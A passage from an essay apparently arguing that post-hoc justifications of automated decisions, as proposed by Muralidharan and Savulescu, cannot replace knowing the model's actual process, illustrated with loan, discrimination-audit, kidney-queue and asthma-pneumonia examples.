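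*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues against systems that largely replace human decision-making, even when people check the outputs. It allows opaque systems in other roles, as long as someone can still explain the decision.

### What different people need to know

A banker deciding whether to accept a model's loan recommendation mainly needs a justification, preferably one with facts they can check. If the file shows that the applicant could not afford the repayments, the banker has a good reason to refuse the loan, no matter how the model reached the same conclusion.

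An applicant who wants to know what would happen next time needs to know how the model behaves. Muralidharan and Savulescu concede that a justification may give bad advice about how to change a model's output. They reply that the applicant has to satisfy the banker, whose reasonable standards should be easier to meet than an algorithm's quirks. But when the lender is automated, the applicant has to satisfy the model.

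Muralidharan and Savulescu also deny that knowing the process helps people challenge a decision, since nobody should challenge a decision that meets the right standards. But a person may need to know the process to discover that a decision doesn't meet them. Suppose a loan applicant's only recorded weakness is a missed payment that belongs to someone else. The model gives the applicant a score of 0.6 and refuses the loan, and a second model justifies the refusal by citing the applicant's recent change of job. A letter with that justification gives the applicant no reason to check the payment record, although correcting it would lower the score to 0.1. American and European law guard against this by requiring lenders to give the reasons they actually used. Muralidharan and Savulescu want rules such as the EU's AI Act to require justifications instead.

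A forbidden ground is even harder to detect. In Muralidharan and Savulescu's example, a bank refuses a loan to Sam, a Black man with a credit score of 680, and tells him that his score is below 720. It refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal letter looks acceptable on its own. Muralidharan and Savulescu recommend regular audits to check that the justifications are consistent. They doubt that inspecting the algorithm would be enough, because past injustice makes race a useful predictor of repayment, and they think even a fair procedure might use it. Loi and colleagues add that a designer may include race to make a model's errors fairer. But where the law forbids lenders to consider race at all, using it is a violation even if it improves the predictions.

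An audit of the letters can also miss the factor that decided the outcome. The lending model grants a loan to someone whose only weakness is a low income, but refuses someone who also has a short address history. A second model could justify that refusal on the ground of low income, and many bankers would agree. Yet the short address history made the difference, and recent immigrants often have one. An auditor can discover this by changing the address history and running the application again. Muralidharan and Savulescu could accept this test, since it doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. But the test provides evidence of what the model did, and the justification didn't include that evidence.

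Sometimes an outcome is right only because of the process that produced it. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 people who need a kidney. The top 50 are white patients who are older and in poor health, and the bottom 50 are Black patients who are young and otherwise healthy. This order seems impossible to justify, but Babic and colleagues suggest that someone might defend it if a random draw had set it, a defence that depends entirely on how the queue came about. It would also be hard to believe, since a fair draw would produce this division about once in 10²⁹ attempts.

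Zerilli accepts that engineers need to know how a model reached its result to find and repair faults. But knowing this may not tell them whether what they have found is a fault. Zerilli cites a system that associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system counted asthma as a good sign could not tell whether this was a medical discovery or a dangerous mistake. They might never have learned that the system used asthma in this way, though, if they had seen only plausible justifications for its individual predictions.
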